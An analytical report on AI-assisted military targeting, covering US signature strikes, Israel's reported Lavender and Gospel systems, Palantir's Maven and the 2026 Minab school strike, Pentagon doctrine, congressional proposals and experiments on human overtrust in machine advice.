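The Bureau's lowest estimate is nearly three times the government's highest. One possible explanation is that the government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The *New York Times* reported this practice in 2012, and Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quoted the report. In 2016 the government denied treating all such men near a target as combatants. Brookman-Byrne adds that journalists may describe people as civilians who had been taking part in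 hostilities, and that officials may have had better intelligence.

Neither side's count can easily show how often signatures wrongly identify someone as a militant. The opinion in *Jaber* quotes a report that the government does not know precisely whom it killed, even after a signature strike. If officials classify the dead by the same pattern that led them to attack, they will record a civilian who fitted the pattern as a militant.

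### American policy since 2025

In October 2022 President Joe Biden required presidential approval for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and "near certainty" that the strikes would not harm civilians, as Kokotakis (2023) reported. President Donald Trump rescinded that policy on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

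An official said in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) that senior officers can now order strikes without White House approval if the targets already have an official terrorist designation. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the change also widened the range of people commanders could target. If a group's designation is enough to make its members targets, officials in Washington choose the group and a commander decides who belongs to it. The White House reported no change in 2025 to its criteria for treating someone as a formal or functional member of a group covered by Congress's 2001 authorisation to use force.

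The administration has also extended military strikes to alleged drug traffickers at sea, though not necessarily with drones. These strikes have killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels since September 2025, according to a count published on 1 December 2026 (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). The White House justifies them as self-defence against trafficking organisations it has designated terrorist.

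After three strikes in February 2026, the military said that intelligence had confirmed the boats were on known trafficking routes and engaged in trafficking. Those criteria are location and behaviour, but a classified legal opinion reportedly relies on allegiance as well. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the opinion treats at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers on a secret list as enemy combatants. Many legal experts reject that classification and regard the dead as civilians.

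TRT World's *US military says 5 killed in strikes on alleged narco-trafficking vessels* noted that the military has not publicly presented evidence linking the boats to trafficking. Relatives of one man, Alejandro Carranza Medina, say he was fishing when a strike destroyed his boat. CBS News' *Death toll from U.S. boat strikes on alleged drug boats climbs* reported that the Pentagon's inspector general plans to examine whether the armed forces followed the six-phase targeting cycle in these attacks, but will not assess whether they were legal.

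## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which propose people and buildings

In American signature strikes, officials defined the pattern, and drone crews and their commanders decided who fitted it. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software has done much of that matching. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost every resident on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. Both are decision-support systems, so people must still order and carry out any attack.

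Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published on 3 April 2024 after interviewing six intelligence officers. The Guardian's own story, as summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, described an AI-powered database that had identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. The two reports do not corroborate each other, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted. Fortune also noted that the officers were unnamed and their claims unverified.

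The evidence has not become much firmer since. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (November 2025), the legal scholar Renato Wolf still treated the facts as disputed and used Lavender only to illustrate how such a system could work.

### How Gospel proposes a building

The Israeli military acknowledged using Gospel in 2021, and the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) reported that several officials had spoken about AI tools for targeting support and intelligence analysis.

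Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer who co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, set out the military's account in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Analysts enter intelligence from many sources, probably including satellite images, drone footage and intercepted calls. Gospel cross-references it and suggests objects that might be military objectives. An analyst then assesses each suggestion under a written procedure that applies the two tests of article 52(2), and can apparently consult the raw intelligence. If the analyst accepts a suggestion, at least one intelligence officer senior to the analyst reviews the decision. A planning cell of operators, analysts and legal advisers decides whether and how to attack. Gospel doesn't estimate civilian harm, which the military assesses separately.

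The military says Gospel identifies objects, not people. But in November 2023, +972 alleged that it recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. If so, Gospel lists some buildings because of a resident's suspected allegiance, and a mistake about who lives in a house can lead it to recommend the wrong one.

The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) put Gospel's output at up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to identify about 50 a year. A senior Israeli intelligence official defended the system as a way to strike precisely with little damage to non-combatants. The Conversation repeated +972's claim that it generates targets "almost automatically". How much people contribute depends partly on staffing. If ten analysts each worked ten hours a day, they could spend an hour on each of 100 proposals, but two analysts would have 12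 minutes for each.

### How Lavender reportedly scores a person

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender was trained on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then looked for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone with several incriminating characteristics got a high rating and automatically became a potential target.

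Lavender designates people by allegiance, which it infers from indirect clues and expresses as a number. The clues mentioned in media reports include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. Wolf calls them proxy features and compares them to a uniform. A soldier is a target because he belongs to an army, and his uniform is good evidence that he does.

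When fighters wear no uniform, analysts must rely on weaker clues, which software can combine. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows ten such clues has a 90 per cent probability of being a member, and someone who shows nine might have an 80 per cent probability. Being female, however, might reduce the probability from 90 to 0.1 per cent.

A clue can also become less useful over time. Moving house often may have distinguished fighters from civilians before the war, but it became common once the war had displaced most of the population. It is not public whether Lavender's designers allowed for this. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza, including Lavender and Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

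The training examples included civil defence workers, according to Fortune's summary. A system trained on such people would partly detect who worked for Gaza's Hamas-run government, a much wider group than the people the law allows an enemy to attack.

The military denied the central claim on the day +972 published it. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the military as saying that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes a statement in which the military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

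In Schmitt's example of how an analyst might use such a database, the military intercepts a call about a future rocket attack from a suspect's phone. An analyst deciding whether the suspect is a lawful target queries Lavender, which returns everything the military has collected on that person. Schmitt adds that Lavender has no "predictive" function, by which he means that it doesn't anticipate who might join an armed group. That doesn't address the allegation by +972's sources that Lavender estimated who already belonged to one.

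The two accounts differ mainly in where the name comes from. In Schmitt's example, an analyst already suspects someone and looks him up in the database, whereas in +972's account the software starts with the population and produces the names. The difference isn't always so clear, because Schmitt also suggests that the database could help planners identify members of armed groups in an area where they intend to operate, which would be a search that starts with a place rather than a suspect.

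### The officers' figures and the military's replies

The figures below come from the officers who spoke to +972 and mostly concern the first weeks of the war. The Israeli military's replies come from its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| Subject | The officers' claim | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | As many as 37,000 at one point | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
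| Errors | About 10 per cent of cases | It gave no error rate, and denied using AI to identify operatives |
| Time per approval | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| What the approver checked | That the target was male | Analysts must verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions |
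| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior member, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Procedures require an individual assessment of each target, not categorical limits |

Most of the replies describe required procedures, so they could be consistent with the officers' accounts of what people did if analysts had ignored their instructions. But +972's sources also alleged that the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the underlying intelligence. This allegation contradicts the military's account of its own rules.

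The reply about the 37,000 people does not establish whether the database ever marked that many. The officers also did not claim that the military attacked everyone marked. The military still had to find each person on the list, and +972 reported that another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people and alerted operators when they arrived home. The military could then attack.

Wolf therefore separates classifying someone as a member from confirming that the person about to be attacked is the one who was classified. If a member lends out his phone, for example, the list may be right about him while the attack is directed at the borrower. With hypothetical figures, if 90 per cent of the people on a list are members, 95 per cent of the alerts refer to the right person, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, about 86 per cent of attacks would be directed at a member whom the list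 had correctly identified.

### Turning a ranking into a list

Lavender ranks people by score, but someone must decide how high a score makes a person a target. One officer told +972 Magazine that the number of people marked changed all the time, depending on where the military set the threshold. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the system started to mark civil defence workers and police officers.

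In an invented example, 30,000 of 1,000,000 adults are members of an armed group. At a middle threshold, the system flags 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 members and 9,700 non-members, so about 26 per cent of the people on the list are there by mistake. The figures for the other two thresholds are also invented.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
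|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 970 | 5% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 29,100 | 38,800 | 57% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 31,200 people, of whom 29,100 are not members. Whoever lowers the threshold makes them all potential targets, although nobody has looked at a new name or learned anything new about anyone. That is a larger choice than any single reviewer makes.

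Lowering the threshold has a military purpose, since the high threshold misses 12,000 of the 30,000 members. An officer might also lower it under pressure to produce more targets. An intelligence officer quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet recalled that superiors constantly demanded more, and a lower threshold would lengthen the list without any new intelligence.

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also covers the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold would spare some civilians but miss some fighters, so those who set it have to estimate both numbers and weigh them against each other. A reviewer who sees one name at a time can't make those estimates for them.

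### What an error rate measures

At the middle threshold, the invented system has at least four error rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members wrongly flagged | 9,700 of 970,000 | 1% |
| All adults wrongly classified | 12,700 of 1,000,000 | 1.3% |
| Members missed | 3,000 of 30,000 | 10% |
| People on the list who are not members | 9,700 of 36,700 | 26% |

A spokesman for the system and a critic could truthfully quote error rates of 1 per cent and 26 per cent respectively, by dividing the same 9,700 mistakes by different totals. The rates are so far apart because non-members far outnumber members, as in the earlier example of a drone signature.

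The list would be even less accurate if fewer of the adults were members. With only 15,000 members, a system that performed equally well on members and non-members would produce a list that was 42 per cent wrong. A list could therefore become less accurate during a war as members died or fled, even if nobody changed the software.

Wolf uses two denominators that are easy to confuse. He first defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets wrongly classified as targets, but later illustrates it with two mistakes in every ten people classified as targets. In the invented example, the first measure gives 1 per cent and the second gives 26 per cent.

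The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender seems to be the share of the people it marked who were marked by mistake. According to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked and found that it was right in 90 per cent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. A post on false positives published by the Lieber Institute likewise concluded that the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

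That estimate could easily be too low. The sample measured the list at one time, and a lower threshold would have brought in more mistakes. The estimate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they accepted a civil defence worker as a Hamas operative, they would have counted him as a correct identification.

Checking that a target is male would have corrected few of these errors. If the system already treats being female as strong evidence against membership, it will flag hardly any women. If 200 of the 9,700 non-members in the invented example are women, and all the members are men, removing the women leaves 9,500 mistakes on a list of 36,500, which is still 26 per cent.

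Wolf measures a reviewer's contribution by the share of the system's false positives that the reviewer catches. Reviewers can recheck the data the software used, though Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a score built from many features. They can also apply their own test. A useful one would draw on evidence the software didn't have, such as a recent report from someone who knows the proposed target.

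### Whether approving a proposal is selection

Schmitt argues that people still select the targets, because neither system makes any decision about identifying or attacking them. Gospel applies the criteria an analyst would otherwise apply by hand, and Lavender does even less. He also thinks the tools can help attackers verify targets by ensuring that an analyst doesn't overlook relevant intelligence. In some circumstances, failing to use them might itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

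He thinks the complaint about 20 seconds is somewhat out of context, because professional armed forces verify targets in a series of steps and the review of Lavender's output is only one of them. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) reports that Israeli experts similarly placed the tools at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target.

An early step can still determine who is targeted. Ekelhof found that analysts do much of the selecting long before an attack. A later step will remove a wrong name only if someone rechecks whether the person is a member. In Schmitt's account, a senior analyst does this recheck, and planners then decide whether and how to attack. If the senior analyst relies mostly on the same score, the recheck adds little.

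Schmitt also makes concessions that his conclusion doesn't reflect. He notes that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that it takes far more effort to verify someone who may be taking part in hostilities but isn't fighting at the time. A man who has just arrived home is much closer to the second case. If the whole check took 20 seconds, it would not meet Schmitt's own standard. He acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses the systems, and he finds reports that analysts accept their output without further assessment "especially troubling".

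In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that such systems are more than aids. Drawing on reported Israeli practice, they argue that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can therefore constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

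A 2025 submission to the United Nations, published by the Asser Institute, explains that human control can look adequate on paper but be superficial in practice, because staff share the decision with software whose complexity and speed limit what they can examine. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks adds that a machine-made list may keep the reviewer from ever seeing other targets or the option of not striking at all.

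Schmitt anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that the tools narrow what an analyst sees, but says they do so by removing information that appears irrelevant. His reply depends on the software removing the right information. A record that a man moved because a bomb had damaged his flat might look irrelevant, although it would explain one of the features that raised his score. Schmitt also argues that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine. Experiments on over-trust give some indication of when people trust the machine instead.

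Dorsey and Bo show that approval can be little more than a formality, though not that it always is. Settling this for a given system would require knowing how many proposals reviewers reject and whether those are the mistaken ones. The Israeli military does not appear to have published either. The rejection rate alone would mean little, because a reviewer who rejected a quarter of the names at random would leave the list just as inaccurate as before.

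The answer also depends on which Pentagon definition is used. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made the "determination" that the 2012 wording required, provided no attack could go ahead without that approval. It is less clear that the officer has made the "identification" in the 2023 wording. If +972's account is right, the officer established only that the target was male, and the software had identified him as a member.

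On that account, the division of work resembles the Harpy's. Commanders decided that members of certain groups were targets, other people chose the training data and the threshold, and a machine found the individuals. An important difference is that the Harpy then attacks by itself. If the military's account is right, however, an analyst identifies each target from intelligence, and Lavender is closer to a database.

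The Geneva definition covers neither system, since neither can engage a target. SIPRI (2025) accepts the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems but warns that it can blur in practice. An autonomous weapon's false identification can lead directly to an attack, whereas a person has a chance to catch a decision-support system's error first. A person who checks only the target's sex will miss nearly all such errors.

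*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the same argument. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The post calls that limit potentially valuable, but doubts that it is enough for a human to authorise the attack.

Approval is more than a formality when the approver can find a reason to refuse that is independent of the score. To do that, the approver needs evidence about the particular person, time to read it and the authority to act on it. Reviewers in a later Israeli campaign may have had more of this evidence. Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2026 about a task force that identified and killed hundreds of people involved in the massacre of 7 October 2023. The task force apparently used captured videos and facial recognition, among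 other sources, so it could start with an act on film and look for the person who committed it.

Facial recognition has a threshold too. If a program wrongly matched one face in 100,000, searching a million faces would produce about ten false matches for each attacker. An analyst can check a match by comparing the film with a photograph of the man, but has no similar way to check a score for allegiance.

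## Maven and the commander's target list

The Israeli officers described approving one name or building at a time. At the start of a large air campaign, a commander may instead approve a ranked list of hundreds of targets without having examined each one. If selecting a target means deciding to approve it, the commander selects all the targets by approving the list. American forces prepare such lists with the help of a program called the Maven Smart System, which they used in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

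### How a commander ranks targets

In American doctrine, ranking targets is part of targeting. The latest public edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, from 2018, defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them. The commander of the joint force ranks the campaign's objectives, and a target matters to the extent that attacking it would serve those objectives. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds that no target is important merely because it exists.

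Air, land and sea commanders nominate targets for a single ranking, the joint integrated prioritised target list. The joint commander can delegate both the approval of this list and the validation of individual targets, so "the commander's decision" may be a subordinate's decision that applies the commander's priorities. For fleeting targets that need an immediate response, the commander can validate a whole set in advance, so that nobody has to wait for a decision when one appears.

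Ground forces keep a shorter list. *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision Making Process*, a chapter of an older US Army manual, explains how staff draw it up. They first identify high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs for his plan. They then play through the coming battle and pick out the high-payoff targets, whose loss would help the friendly plan. If the enemy needs bridging lorries to cross a river, the lorries are high-value targets. But a commander who wants the enemy to cross into an ambush would leave the lorries alone, so they would not be high-payoff targets.

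The high-payoff target list ranks these targets, and the commander approves a table setting out which to attack, when, how and with what effect. The ranking also influences what the force finds. According to the manual, there are never enough sensors to detect everything, so staff point radars and other sensors towards the targets they most want.

Target selection standards determine whether a sighting is good enough to act on. They specify how accurate the location must be, how recent the sighting must be and whether the target may be moving. Suppose the standards for a rocket launcher require a location accurate to 100 metres, a sighting in the past 30 minutes and a stationary vehicle. A report that locates a launcher to within 80 metres but is 45 minutes old is too old to meet them. The manual calls such a sighting a "target indicator", and soldiers don't attack unless a second report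 meets the standards. With the commander's permission, a sensor can send data on a high-payoff target directly to a firing unit.

These standards filter out poor sightings, much as the Harpy's threshold filters out poor matches. Despite their name, they aren't used to choose between targets. If the list ranks kinds of equipment, the commander's role is also much like a Harpy crew's. The commander chooses the kinds, their order and the quality of evidence required, and soldiers then find the individual launcher.

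### What Maven does at each step

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. Probasco (2024) classed it as a decision-support system in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The table takes its account of the people involved from that study, and its description of the software's newer functions from Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

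| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Highlights possible targets in images | Analysts choose which recognition programs to run and review what they highlight |
| Identifying | Classifies the objects | Staff narrow them down to valid, lawful targets |
| Ranking | Ranks targets by strategic importance | Decision-makers choose which to attack |
| Pairing with a weapon | Recommends a weapon and drafts a legal justification | Staff assign the target to a firing unit |
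| Approving | Passes the request up the chain of command | Someone with authority approves or refuses |
| Attacking | Passes the approved target to the unit | The unit fires |
| Assessing | Stores the damage reports | Analysts examine the damage |

According to Military Times, the ranking and the draft justifications come from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In the process Probasco described, an analyst must review the image, a decision-maker must choose the target, and a unit must fire. Maven shortens the time between these steps. Army doctrine, rather than the software, determines who must approve an attack.

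Ranking is the step that matters most to the idea that a commander selects the targets, because under doctrine the commander sets the priorities while staff do much of the identifying. Maven automates clerical work if it only applies the commander's priorities, but if it determines strategic importance independently, it also automates some of the judgments that made the list the commander's. There is no public information on how closely its rankings follow a commander's guidance.

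### Twenty people and a thousand decisions an hour

Probasco and her team studied the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

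The corps compared itself with the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. That cell drew on more than 2,000 staff. Using Maven, the corps matched its performance with about 20 people. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them.

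If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds. In 3.6 seconds, a commander might be able to dismiss a lorry that software has mistaken for a tank, but could not establish what a building is used for. A commander could decide that quickly only by relying on work others had already done.

Other figures from the same period are mixed. C4ISRNET reported that the corps could complete a "target pass", sending a target digitally to a shooter, in under a minute. But Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Pentagon data published in 2024, which Air Force Times cites, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy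 fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. These figures are for software that is now more than two years old.

The comparison with Iraq measures staffing and efficiency, not how often either cell chose the wrong target. A live-fire range is also a poor place to test whether a site's use has changed since somebody listed it.

### Maven in the war with Iran

General Michael Kurilla commanded the corps when Scarlet Dragon began. He later led Central Command, the American command for the Middle East, and introduced elements of Maven there. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

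The fullest account of how staff used Maven is a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that AI helped staff process information quickly while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a larger role for AI, saying that planners used to ask software how to destroy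 a given target and now also ask it which targets to attack. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can have the final authority over a list that software has largely compiled.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds while school was in session. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the Guard's compound.

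Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's investigation reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible, but by October the government had still not publicly accepted this. That month, aides to the defence secretary told staff they intended to hold back the full report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from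 unnamed officials.

Those officials described an error that was years old. American databases listed the site as a Guard facility, which it had once been. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the listing stayed the same.

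The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the playground was already visible in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the military's imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

As the war approached, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and the system's recommendations for the first day included it. The commander's priorities probably made the old error more dangerous. The building would have ranked lower if the database had listed it as a disused warehouse, and it might never have reached an approved list.

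Later stages of review did not catch the mistake. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams examined the site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine before Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. It is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

### Whether AI had a role

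As the New Indian Express points out, the reporting does not establish that AI first identified the school as a target or independently decided to attack it. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that people were to blame because they had supplied Maven with outdated data, which is a fair account of where the error began.

According to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on the software for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

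Maven had some part in the selection, at least in the broad sense that military staffs use, because it turned a wrong database entry into a recommendation. It is unknown whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same recommendation, though they would have spent longer on each entry.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also suggested that software could compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. The Minab school had its own website and was active on social media.

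### Approving an entry that is out of date

People selected the target at Minab under any of the usual definitions. The missiles do not appear to have chosen a target in flight. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly on given coordinates. Rules that apply only when a weapon selects its own target would not have covered the strike.

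It is harder to say what the commander had selected. The entry described a Guard facility and gave a set of coordinates. Once the school had separated from the base, the description fitted the base next door, but the coordinates led to the school. In the convoy example, the description and the location also stopped matching when the general's car turned off and the vet's car reached the bridge. In the terms of the Pentagon's directive, the commander's "determination" in 2026 relied on an "identification" someone else had made years before.

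Checking the location again would not have helped, because the location was accurate. NATO's definition of positive identification also includes function, which is often hard to observe directly, according to Air Force doctrine. The target selection standards in the Army manual cover location, time and posture, but not function. A building easily meets the location and posture standards. A time limit would have stopped this attack only if it ran from when someone last confirmed what the building was for.

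Applying such a limit might not take a prohibitive amount of work. If analysts spent 15 minutes comparing each of 1,000 entries with a recent image and a public map, 25 of them could check the whole list in one ten-hour day. Some sites would need much longer, and some civilian uses can't be seen from above. A walled-off school with a painted playground would have been among the easier cases.

This bears on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in that duty at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

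Old intelligence alone may not show that. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, but that the first images and intelligence are "just the start". He called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards. On his account, the more serious fault was that nobody effectively rechecked the entry.

A commander could reasonably reply that approving 1,000 targets cannot mean vouching for each one, and that armies have staffs so that commanders can rely on them. Approval then means choosing the priorities and judging that the process behind the list is sound. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for checking targets, according to the officials, and Hegseth's cuts removed people who did the checking. Leaders who make such decisions change the process they are relying on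 and, as with the threshold for a system like Lavender, can affect more targets than any single reviewer does.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected shift from current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

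Initiating an action could mean nominating a target or starting an attack. Maven already comes close to the first when it recommends targets from the data that staff have given it. In the second case, a person would only supervise, as at the last level of the scale adapted from Sharkey. That would be a far larger change, and the weapons involved might need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

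The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and for compliance with the law of war. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years. It is unclear whether the revision reflects anything learned from Minab.

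When Bloomberg asked about this doctrine, a Pentagon official denied that the department's AI autonomously selects targets and said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Minab shows that having a human in the loop guarantees little, since people took part at several stages and the wrong entry got through all of them.

### Proposals in Congress

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, and it is unclear whether it also covers software like Maven. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it. The committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the guidelines would cover software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks.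 The proposal is separate from the revision of the directive that President Trump ordered in June.

The phrase "materially influence" avoids the dispute over who selects the target. An official could argue that Maven doesn't select targets, but could hardly deny that its ranked list of recommended targets influences the decision to attack them. The phrase is also broad, and might cover a program that summarises weather reports for pilots. Clark called the proposal a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight but warned that unnecessary constraints could lead to missed opportunities.

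Software guidelines would have prevented the Minab strike only if they also covered the data. A rule could require Maven to display when someone last confirmed a site's function, or make staff responsible for checking any entry older than a set limit. The committee's broad wording allows such rules but does not require them.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, *S. 4656* (2026), on secure and accountable use of AI by the department. The House committee's defence bill would also require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft would compel the report's release.

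The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, while Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text in November.

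## Experiments on people who approve a machine's choice

Several people handled the Minab entry before the strike, and one Israeli officer described approving names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. It is hard to know how much judgment these people exercised, because nobody recorded what they would have decided without the software. Experimenters can record what people decide without it, and they can also deliberately give bad advice and count how many people follow it.

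### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In the first of two experiments, 135 undergraduates each completed 12 flights. On each flight, a student saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four showed an enemy symbol and four a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had shown.

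After the student answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. The student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told the student that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the student's, but it could not process the images. It disagreed with the student on half the flights, regardless of who was right, and students never learned whether they had answered correctly. The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 Americans.

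| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with a student at random, its answer was less accurate than a guess. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was right only when the student was wrong, about 28 per cent of the time. A student who ignored the robot would have stayed at about 72 per cent accuracy, and one who always gave in would have dropped to about 28 per cent.

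The participants kept some judgment of their own. In both experiments they were less likely to give in when their first answer had been right. Students who held firm had averaged 66 per cent confidence in their first answer, against 49 per cent for those who gave in. Students who gave in were no more confident afterwards, so many seem to have deferred without being convinced. But when the robot agreed with students, their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, although its agreement was worthless as evidence.

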